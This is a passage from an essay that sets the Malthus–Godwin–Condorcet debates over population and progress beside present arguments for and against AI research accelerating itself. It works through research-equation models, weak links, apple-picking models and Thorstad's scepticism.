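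In a later edition, which Hazlitt quotes, Malthus illustrated his view with a man locked in a room, who is confined by the walls even if he never touches them. Hazlitt retorted that the man has a whole suite of rooms and keeps to one of them out of bad temper, laziness or stupidity.

Hazlitt is right that laws, landowners and the cost of a passage can keep people hungry when there is land to spare. But Malthus had already allowed for empty land with his reservoir, and at his rate of increase the population would double twice and fill Godwin's uncultivated land within fifty years.

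### The collapse of Godwin's equal society

Malthus imagined that Britain had adopted Godwin's system in full, to show how soon population growth would cause trouble. In this Britain, war, unhealthy trades and crowded cities are gone. Seven million people live in clean, roomy houses in hamlets and on farms, and they share the work and divide the food according to need. Men and women form and end partnerships as they please. Nobody worries about supporting children, because surplus food goes wherever it is needed.

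Malthus could think of no society more favourable to population than this one. He expected that hardly one woman in a hundred would reach 23 without a family. The population might double in less than 15 years, but he again assumed 25.

Malthus thought that to feed the growing population, everybody would have to spend about half the day on farm work, rather than the half hour Godwin had estimated. People would also have to plough up the pastures and nearly give up meat, but they would then lose the cattle whose manure kept the soil fertile. Malthus doubted that these changes could double the harvest, but granted it for the sake of argument. In his scenario, there are fourteen million people after 25 years and enough food for them, nearly all of it vegetable.

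After fifty years there are 28 million people and food for 21 million. Long before that, people start to pick corn before it is ripe and hide more than their share. Mothers of large families no longer get help, children sicken, and people act from self-love instead of benevolence. All this happens without any bad laws, monopolies or private property to blame.

Malthus gave two dates for the collapse: thirty years in the chapter's heading and "within fifty" in the text. The two are compatible because the shortage begins just after year 25 and then steadily worsens. If food and population both grow smoothly, there are about 16.1 million people in year 30 and food for 15.4 million, so rations are only about 4% short, compared with 25% by year 50.

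The survivors would then hold a convention. They would divide up the land to get as much food as possible, and protect each man's stock with severe penalties, even death. To slow population growth, they would make every man responsible for his own children, which amounts to bringing back marriage. This was the real answer to Godwin, who had blamed property and marriage for people's vices. Malthus argued that scarcity causes the vices, and that people invented property and marriage to contain them.

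### Two arguments about motive

Malthus had another objection to Condorcet that doesn't depend on the ratios. Condorcet had proposed insurance funds, drawn from people's savings, to support the old, widows and orphans and to give young people the capital to start work and a family. He also wanted credit for people without great fortunes. Malthus replied that fear of want makes people work. If the funds treated the idle and the industrious alike, fewer people would exert themselves. If officials investigated who deserved help, the result would be the English poor laws on a larger scale.

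Malthus made this objection too hastily. A fund that pays out to people who have saved does not treat them like the idle, and a man of thirty who is promised a pension in old age still has good reasons to work. The objection is stronger against giving capital or credit to people who have saved nothing.

Malthus also argued that bodily needs first drive people to think. In the last two chapters of the *Essay*, he described the world as a process by which God forms mind out of matter, with the wants of the body first waking the mind. A savage, he wrote, would "slumber for ever under his tree" if hunger and cold did not rouse him. If food and population had grown at the same rate, he thought, people might never have left the savage state. Godwin expected people with plenty of leisure to turn to inquiry, but Malthus expected most of them to sink "to the level of brutes".

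Malthus had little evidence that the mind needs hunger to keep it active. He remarked that the most fertile countries do not have the sharpest people, and that younger brothers are said to be more talented than elder ones because they have to make their own way. But the younger sons of gentlemen were not hungry. Their example supports the idea that ambition spurs effort, and ambition would survive in a society where everyone had enough to eat. Malthus also thought extreme poverty was as bad for the mind as great riches, and wished that more people could belong to the middle ranks. The contents list for his last chapter, which *Parallel Chapters* reprints, mentions "intellectual wants" kept up by the endless variety of nature, and if curiosity can keep the mind active, hunger is not necessary.

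If the pressure of population drives people to farm better and think harder, knowledge and the total harvest may keep growing while labourers stay poor. Malthus's case is therefore a much stronger objection to the hope of comfort for everybody, which Godwin and Condorcet shared, than to Condorcet's claim that knowledge can grow without any assignable limit.

### Godwin's replies of 1801 and 1820

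Godwin first replied in a pamphlet of 1801. He accepted both of Malthus's ratios, praised him for a real addition to political economy, and disputed only his conclusion. Godwin argued that misery and vice had never been the only checks on population. Some ancient societies had exposed unwanted infants. He hoped nobody would need to revive the practice, but he thought it better than the checks Malthus described. He also argued that prudence and pride already made people in England think hard before marrying.

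Godwin then worked out how much restraint a fully populated country would need. Two children per marriage would replace the parents, but since no more than two in three children reached adulthood, each marriage could have three. He raised the figure to four because some people never marry and some marriages are childless. For four to keep the population level, one adult in four would have to have no children. The limit would also fall as health improved. If every child survived, the same society could allow fewer than three per marriage. Still, limiting families to two or three children is far less severe than mass starvation, and Godwin had shown that the sacrifice was smaller than frightened readers supposed.

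The clergyman and wit Sydney Smith, in his *Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* in the *Edinburgh Review*, approved of Godwin's retreat on other subjects and had hoped for "a radical cure". But the remarks on population convinced him that Godwin was a "case for life".

By 1820 Godwin had changed his mind about the ratios. In *Of Population*, Godwin argued that the doubling every 25 years rested on a single case, a century and a half of growth in one group of colonies. Benjamin Franklin, the first to claim such rapid growth there, was an American patriot writing to glorify his country, and he had assumed eight births to a marriage, against four in Europe, without saying why. Malthus had also cited the great mathematician Leonhard Euler for a doubling in under thirteen years. Godwin explained that Euler had only worked out sums for another writer, using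 birth and death rates that the writer had made up. One might as well cite an algebra textbook, he said, to prove that somebody once paid four and a half million pounds for a horse. (The book's price starts at a farthing and doubles at each of 32 steps.)

Godwin also objected that the ratio implied absurd results. Malthus had recently suggested calculating how long people would take to fill the visible universe at four per square yard, and the answer was 1,800 years. The objection fails because Malthus never said that people would multiply like that. He inferred from the absurdity of the result that something must always have stopped them.

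Godwin's complaint about the evidence is better. He wrote that he would have "gained my cause" once readers doubted the exact ratio. That is too quick, because a population that doubles more slowly still outgrows a food supply that rises by fixed amounts, though it does so much later. If food grows as in Malthus's table, a population that doubles every fifty years runs short after about 130 years, and one that doubles every century runs short after more than 400. The danger would then be remote again, provided that farmers could increase food production at a rate Malthus himself considered far too generous.

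### Moral restraint

Malthus himself made the largest concession. In his second edition (1803), which was about four times as long as the first according to *Parallel Chapters*, he added a check he called moral restraint, which means delaying marriage until one can support a family and staying chaste until then. This preventive check involves neither misery nor vice, so the sixth premise of his 1798 argument was false.

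Malthus tried to limit the damage to his case. In a passage that Hazlitt quotes, he challenged Godwin to name any past check on population, other than moral restraint, that did not fall under misery or vice, and he said moral restraint had acted "with very inconsiderable force". That may have been true of the past, but it doesn't show that moral restraint must always be weak, and in 1798 Malthus had claimed to know what could never happen.

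Hazlitt complained that Malthus "gives up his principle, but retains his conclusion". Malthus granted, for the sake of argument, that the people in Godwin's society would live by reason, but then had them multiply as if they could not foresee famine. He could fairly have objected that people will never be so reasonable, but that objection does not depend on the food supply.

Hazlitt also argued that there would be no sudden catastrophe. As the population grew, hardship would gradually return to about the level of his own day, and would then deter people from having more children. This concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because a perfect society that slides back to the condition of England in 1807 has lost everything it gained, as Malthus predicted. Hazlitt answered that the earth might by then hold ten times as many people in the same comfort, which he considered a great good in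 itself. Malthus measured improvement by how well people live, while Hazlitt also counted an increase in the number of people with tolerable lives.

Hazlitt reports one further defence, that moral restraint gets its strength from selfish motives. I think this is Malthus's best surviving point against Godwin.

A labourer in England who has six children must feed all six. In a society of seven million people who share everything equally, the parents of an extra child bear only a few ten-millionths of its cost, so each couple can have a large family at everybody else's expense. Godwin had admitted in 1801 that a man might leave his neighbours to support his children, but he believed that people whom society had raised above poverty, and who understood the danger, would be ashamed to. Neither Malthus nor Godwin had evidence about how people would behave in such a society.

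Even if Malthus was right about this, the point is narrower than his original one, because it counts only against sharing the cost of children among everybody, not against other kinds of improvement. It also makes the outcome depend on human institutions, which determine who pays for children. Malthus had dismissed such institutions in 1798 as "mere feathers" floating on the surface.

Against Condorcet, Malthus was left with the conditional claim that larger harvests will make nobody better off for long unless people limit their families. Condorcet had said much the same, and expected people to limit them. The remaining dispute is whether comfort makes people more or less prudent. In the earlier example, population growth consumed the gain from the plough because people with 120 units of food multiplied faster than people with 100. If they chose smaller families and their numbers stayed level,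 they would keep the extra 20 units.

Malthus never withdrew the story of Godwin's society, but he had softened it by the sixth edition, of 1826. In that edition, the population grows from eleven million to 44 million in the first fifty years, with food for only 33 million. The convention no longer threatens thieves with death, and Malthus says human institutions "often are" causes of mischief. In 1798 he had called misery the inevitable result of the laws of nature, and he now added "in the present stage of man's existence", which leaves room for a later stage in which people escape it.

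## The case that AI research could accelerate on its own

Malthus argued that a better harvest leads to more people, who eat up the gain. People who think AI research could accelerate on its own expect a growing population of automated researchers to have the opposite effect. Better algorithms let a company run more of these researchers on the same chips, and they find still better algorithms. The most detailed version of this case is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Economists and AI companies have since added to the argument.

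### Copying researchers

Training an AI model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because a company with four times the compute will typically train a model twice the size on twice the data. Each copy then takes twice as much compute to run, but the company has four times as much, so it can run twice as many copies.

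Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people research AI software, and that most of them do not work on the most capable systems. A million copies of an AI as good as leading researchers would therefore be an enormous addition. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a more specific example, in which a company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. The speed probably helps more than the numbers. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, so 30 of them might get only five or six times as much done as one. A single researcher who thinks 30 times as fast avoids this duplication, though experiments will still take time.

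Counting copies could overstate the gain. Recent models do better when they think for longer, which takes more compute, and the first AI to match an expert might need thousands of seconds of thinking for every second the expert needs. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought replies that this wouldn't last, because the compute needed for a given result was already halving about every six months. At that rate, the same chips would do four times as much research a year later.

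The case for acceleration assumes that AI can do the research. Anthropic argues that ideas that transform the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Its models are good at that kind of work. In a project the company published in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic admits that its models are still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that present methods might never close the gap.

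Even if they do, copying speeds up research only once. A laboratory that replaces a thousand people with a million copies will work faster, but it will keep speeding up only if better algorithms add researchers faster than discoveries get harder to make.

### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones used in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as

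*Ȧ* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *Ȧ* is its improvement per unit of time. *R* is research effort, and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort multiplies progress by 2^*λ*, so progress doubles if *λ* is 1 and rises by 41% if *λ* is 0.5. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

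The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

If *A* doubles while the effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^*β*. When *β* is 1, the growth rate halves, so each doubling takes the same researchers twice as long as the last.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many researchers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, or *R* = *cA* for some constant *c*, and the growth rate becomes

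*Ȧ*/*A* = *δ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

The growth rate therefore rises with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*, and falls if *λ* is smaller. Define the returns to research as

*r* = *λ*/*β*.

Progress accelerates on its own when *r* is greater than 1. The test of Cunningham and colleagues gives the same result, because the elasticity of *Ȧ* with respect to *A* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

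People can try to measure *r* before AI takes over the research. Suppose efficiency and human effort have each been growing at a steady rate. In the formula for the growth rate, *R*^*λ* and *A*^*β* must then be growing equally fast, so efficiency is growing *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort. If effort doubles every year and efficiency every eight months, *r* is 1.5, meaning that efficiency doubles one and a half times whenever cumulative research doubles. In the earlier example of two laboratories, *r* is about 0.63 for the one where each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, and about 1.7 for the one where it takes one and a half times as much.

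Setting *R* equal to *cA* is a strong assumption. Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Suppose a company learns to make a model half the size without losing any ability. Running it takes half as much compute, and training it takes a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs half as much data. Training efficiency has quadrupled, but the company can run only twice as many copies. If every improvement were like this, and companies used them only to run more copies, *r* would have to exceed 2.

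Forethought expects the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it to fall at about the same rate, since some techniques reduce only the latter. A company can also use more efficient training to make a more capable model. To cover such cases, Forethought counts an improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much research ability as doubling the number of copies would. This makes research effort proportional to software by definition, but it also means that figures for training compute alone can't determine *r*.

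### How long each doubling takes

When AI supplies the effort, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Suppose *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes one year. If *λ* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and the infinite series adds up to about 7.7 years. If *λ* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table shows the total time in years.

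| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | *λ* = 0.8 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about a million times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 30 | about a billion times | 424 | 30 | 7.6 |

A *λ* of 1.2 exceeds the usual maximum of 1. But the timetable depends only on the difference between *λ* and *β*, so *λ* = 1 with *β* = 0.8 gives the same figures.

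The columns differ little at first, though the gap is enormous by the end. After five doublings, the accelerating process is only about a year ahead of the steady one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reports a similar result from a different model, in which AI research can cross the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration before anyone notices a change in pace. Rapid progress alone doesn't show that research has crossed the threshold, because more staff or chips can also speed it up.

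In the short run, the starting pace can matter more than *r*. Forethought imagines that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If *r* is 0.7 and no work is duplicated, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. The accelerating process in the table takes almost four years to improve that much. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the first ten take about 80 days.

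### When AI can do only part of the research

In the simple equation, many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do, and treats the tasks as complements, so that extra work on one can't readily make up for too little work on another.

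Suppose only people can do 10% of the work, and extra work on other tasks can't make up for it at all. People can then concentrate on that 10%, but even unlimited AI labour on the rest will make research at most ten times as fast. More copies of the same model won't raise the limit. A model that can do half of the remaining human tasks raises it to twenty, but this does little good if the company's chips can run only a few copies. (If extra work on other tasks can make up for part of the shortage, the limit is higher, but there still is one.)

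Tadepalli shows that a software intelligence explosion requires both the AI workforce and the limit set by human tasks to more than double with each doubling of cumulative research. Each has its own version of *r*, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower value.

This makes the condition harder to meet but removes the need for full automation. People can keep doing some of the research forever, as long as their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough. Anthropic makes a similar but looser argument. It says that even if its models never learn to choose good research directions, people can spend most of their time on that few per cent of the work, and the result will be "compounding acceleration". By Tadepalli's reasoning, the acceleration would not keep compounding if the human share stuck at 5%. Research might become many times faster, but once it reached the limit set by the human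 tasks, better AI could add no more speed.

### Why the process need not last

Infinitely many doublings in 7.7 years are impossible, and advocates don't claim otherwise. Forethought argues that progress on a fixed stock of chips must eventually slow because signals take time to cross a chip and a finite stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms. As research approaches these physical limits, *r* must fall, and it might fall much sooner for other reasons.

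But a process that stops after ten doublings would still make the same chips about a thousand times as productive in less than six years. To rule that out, critics must argue that the limit is close, though advocates can't show that it is far away. Forethought considers a long run of acceleration plausible, but admits tremendous uncertainty about how much further AI could improve beyond the first systems that can do all the research.

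Burtsev models such a growth spurt within a single approach to building AI. A new approach could then start another.

A spurt also has a maximum speed, because a discovery adds to research capacity only after it has been built into a working model. If each gain leads to one 50% larger in the next model, and a new model takes six months to develop, gains can't grow by more than 50% every six months, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. The simple equation leaves out this delay, so its shortest doubling times shouldn't be taken literally. Laboratories could still speed up by shortening the cycle, and Forethought suggests that better algorithms would help by making training runs quicker.

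### Loops through revenue, chips and data

A software intelligence explosion would happen on a fixed stock of chips, but companies are unlikely to stop buying more. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and companies can use these to train larger models, run more experiments and run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think this revenue loop is clearly operating already within individual companies. Economic growth also produces more training data. AI might also help engineers design better chips, so that the same money buys more compute.

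These loops can add to the software loop. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the software loop contributes *r* if effort is proportional to efficiency. Spending on training compute and data adds a second amount, and spending on research compute adds a third. Progress accelerates on its own if the total exceeds 1. If *r* is 0.7 and each kind of spending adds 0.2, the total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even though it would slow down with the software loop alone.

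For simplicity, they assume that a 1% rise in output leads to 1% more new chips and data. This is optimistic if chip factories are already running at capacity. They roughly estimate that the software loop alone is below the threshold in 2026, though getting stronger.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the idea to an economy where research in one industry helps research in others. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's output became infinite. A real economy would depart from the model before then. Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, though that is a demanding condition.

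*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the loops outside software might take five to 20 years rather than a few months. They could still speed up growth a great deal if the software loop proved too weak to do so alone.

Companies also learn from each other. Burtsev shows that progress across several laboratories can accelerate even if it wouldn't at any one of them. Suppose a laboratory's improvements to its AI make up for only 60% of the extra difficulty of its next discoveries, so its gains fade. If two such laboratories also help each other by the same 60%, the two effects add up to 120%, and their gains grow. A laboratory that measured only its own feedback would not detect this acceleration.

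### How the claim goes beyond Condorcet's

Condorcet's argument has much the same structure, with brains in place of chips, but the research equation shows that his conclusion requires much less. Suppose the number of researchers never grows, as would happen in Condorcet's future once everyone had schooling and the population had levelled off. According to the equation, *A*^*β* then increases by the same amount every year. Efficiency rises in a straight line if *β* is 1, and roughly like the square root of time, which is much slower, if *β* is 2. Either way it eventually passes any given level, so improvement is indefinite in Condorcet's strict sense even if discoveries get harder very quickly. The equation assumes there is no ceiling on knowledge, however, so it doesn't prove him right.

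In the modern argument, every discovery enlarges the research workforce, whereas Condorcet's schools could enlarge it only once. This growth could make progress accelerate, but only if *r* is greater than 1. In the table's slowest column, *r* is 0.8, so progress does not accelerate, but it still produces a billionfold improvement in 424 years.

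## The case that AI self-improvement will slow down

Most sceptics about AI could accept a billionfold improvement in 424 years, which would have delighted Condorcet. They deny only that progress will keep speeding up. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes that a long period of accelerating growth will follow and leave people far behind. One advocate of that view, the philosopher David Chalmers, described a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

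### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it starts out improbable and so needs unusually strong evidence. If its probability starts at 1%, advocates would need evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to raise that probability to 50%. Showing that acceleration is physically possible is much weaker evidence than that.

Thorstad starts out doubtful partly because fast growth seldom lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Under a famous model from 1960, it would have reached infinity by 2026, but the United Nations later projected that it would level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad calls extending such a trend a "Malthusian mistake". The name is unfair to Malthus, who argued that something must always stop people from multiplying at their full rate. Like Thorstad, Malthus put the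 burden of proof on those who predict a radical change. In his remark about ostriches, he asked them for signs that the change had begun.

Advocates of AI acceleration can meet part of that demand. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is more than nine doublings in seven years, so a forecast of ten more is not extraordinary in itself. But companies achieved those doublings while rapidly adding researchers and chips. Anyone who expects the doublings to come faster and faster without such additions still bears Thorstad's burden of proof, which grows with every further doubling they predict.

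### From transistors to intelligence

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble because the difficulty comes from the problem, no matter who works on it. But the research equation already accounts for this through *β*, and progress can still accelerate if each discovery adds enough research capacity.

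He also expects physical limits to slow progress in AI, as they are doing in chips, whose smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. This argument resembles Wallace's objection more than Malthus's, and it counts against acceleration only if the limit is close.

A more unusual argument is that growth in compute is a poor measure of growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than exponentially.

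However, whether progress is linear depends on the scale. In chess, gaining 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. The case for acceleration depends on how much research gets done, not on a scale of intelligence, and a company that can run twice as many copies of a model has twice the workforce.

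Thorstad's replies to two older arguments for an intelligence explosion are stronger. Chalmers held that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. He pointed out that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

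The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a formula in 2014. The rate at which intelligence *I* grows is the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort is proportional to *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that

d*I*/d*t* = *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*²,

which has an elasticity of 2 and reaches infinity at a definite date. He supported this by asking readers to imagine that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with the historical trend. But the effort had not been constant. By 2014, as Thorstad points out, keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about 18 times as much research as in 1971.

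These replies succeed, but they don't refute the newer argument. Forethought's report, published a year after Thorstad's paper, assumes that discoveries get harder and makes acceleration depend on whether *r* exceeds 1.

### Weak links

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, as human tasks do in Tadepalli's model. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of the work but not the other ten. If it does the 90 days' work *s* times as fast, the project as a whole goes

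1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*)

times as fast.

| Speed of AI's share of the work | Length of project in days | Overall gain | Time spent on the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Instantaneous | 10 | 10 times | 100% |

Most of the gain comes early. Once AI works a hundred times as fast, making it infinitely fast saves less than one more day.

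The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks weak links. He observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the idea to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. By the arithmetic in the table, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% larger.

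The weak-links argument is the sceptics' closest parallel to Malthus's two ratios, because the slow-growing quantity limits how useful the fast-growing one can be. But Malthus thought population growth would cancel each gain and leave labourers as poor as before, whereas a laboratory that becomes ten times as fast keeps that speed.

The slow share can also shrink, and each time it halves, the maximum gain doubles. There is some evidence of this even in choosing what to research, which people often expect to remain human work. In Anthropic's comparisons, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models it released in 2025. But more intelligence may not speed up some of the remaining tasks, such as waiting for an experiment to finish.

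Jones himself expects the slow share to shrink. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, yet output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at the old growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. In his slides, Jones describes this as an explosion that happens "slowly". If machines eventually do everything, income in the model becomes infinite in finite time. If people keep a few tasks forever, growth ends up at the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. The two paths are very similar for the first 75 years, so people living through them could not easily tell which one they were on.

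The timing in this model is much less trustworthy than its structure. These numbers come from a January 2026 draft marked "very preliminary". Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of past automation by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did at different dates, and they call this the key weak link in their results. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mostly because it predicts earlier automation.

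Jones is also writing about a whole economy, in which people build houses, grow food and move goods. A laboratory that improves software on a fixed stock of chips needs far less physical work. It has its own weak links, possibly including the compute for experiments, but AI research could speed up a great deal before national income grew much faster.

### Apples within reach

The argument from copying assumes that more AI researchers get more research done. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) question this in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. In their model, people can reach every apple, while AI agents pick faster and more cheaply but reach only the lower branches.

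Let *h* be the share of apples within the agents' reach. People find apples at a rate *p* for each unit of money spent on them, and agents at a rate *q*. After spending *x* on people and *y* on agents, the share of apples left is

*h* × e^(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*px*).

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the tree and find apples five times as fast as people do for the same money (*p* = 1 and *q* = 5). The table shows the share of apples left.

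| Total spending | People only | Agents only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 45% | 43% |
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% | 10% |

The agents pick quickly at first, then stall with 40% of the apples still on the tree. The best plan is to spend the first 0.36 units on agents and the rest on people. After the switch, people pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of spending as they would have without the agents, so the agents produce a jump but no lasting increase in pace.

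Extra copies of a model add little, because they find the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty judged that an agent in early 2026 could improve a leading algorithm about as much as a professional could in a week, or in a month on a looser reading of the evidence, but that running the agent twice would not give two weeks' worth of improvement. If they are right, a million copies of such a model would add much less than a million times what one copy adds.

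The evidence for a slowdown comes mostly from small training problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Many were adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, an optimiser called Muon, reduced the time by 21%, while two of the patches credited to AI reduced it by about 1% each. These results predate mid-April 2026, and later models may do much better, so they are better evidence for the pattern than for the limits of current agents.

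One reply is that the next agent will be able to make improvements that the current one can't. Each new model then brings another jump, and with models arriving every few months, the jumps may look like steady progress. Cunningham and Shetty accept that the process could sustain itself. They measure an agent's reach by the length of the tasks it can do, in human working time. If every doubling of that length lets agents improve the next generation of models by more than one doubling, growth is explosive. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond agents' current reach. Human discoveries also create new improvements within agents' reach, since a new optimiser comes with settings for agents to tune, but the simple model of this process leaves that out.

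Malthus made no similar objection, because it assumes two kinds of worker with different abilities. Condorcet, who argued the opposite case, came close to it when he wrote hopefully about the small contributions of people of modest ability.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could accelerate and then stop accelerating even while AI keeps getting better at the work it does. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each taking half the compute, and that AI can improve only the second. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* follows from adding their costs:

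1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

When the second process becomes ten times as efficient, the two processes together use 55% of the resources they did before. When it becomes a hundred times as efficient, they use 50.5%. Overall efficiency can never double, because the first process still uses as many resources as it did before.

The feedback weakens as the second process improves, as in the earlier weak-link calculation, but with compute in place of days. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the tenfold gain it adds 0.09%, and after the hundredfold gain 0.01%. An elasticity that began above 1 can therefore fall below it, and the spurt ends unless AI starts to improve the first process too. The spurt can also end because the second process has a low ceiling of its own.

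How much a spurt matters depends on how much of the cost AI can reduce. If AI can reduce only half the cost, the gain is at most twofold. The limit rises to tenfold at 90% and a thousandfold at 99.9%. Cunningham and colleagues remark that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration "would be notable", and a tenfold gain in a few months would presumably qualify. They expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures.

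### Improvement needs a test

The need to check results may itself limit AI self-improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every method of self-improvement depends on a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Models that train on their own output do well in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can catch mistakes, but get worse where mistakes can't be caught. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. In nearly all the research surveyed, a person still audits the results.

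The survey can't show how far this holds inside the leading companies, which publish only part of what they do. Much AI research does have a clear test, such as training time or compute use. A company can automate the search for improvements on these measures without solving the harder problem of deciding which goals are worth testing for. Its models might then rapidly become better at optimising algorithms but not at most other things.

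Malthus did not need this objection either, because hunger is an unmistakable test. The closest parallel in the older debate is Condorcet's assumption that voters make their mistakes independently, which a model violates when it grades its own work.

### The pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the main limit lies outside the laboratory. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products and from diffusion, the spread of those products into ordinary use. In his slides, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention, AI code editors as an example of products, and individuals making simple apps as an example of early adoption. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences,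 Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to trail the technology by decades, because institutions and regulators limit how quickly people adopt it.

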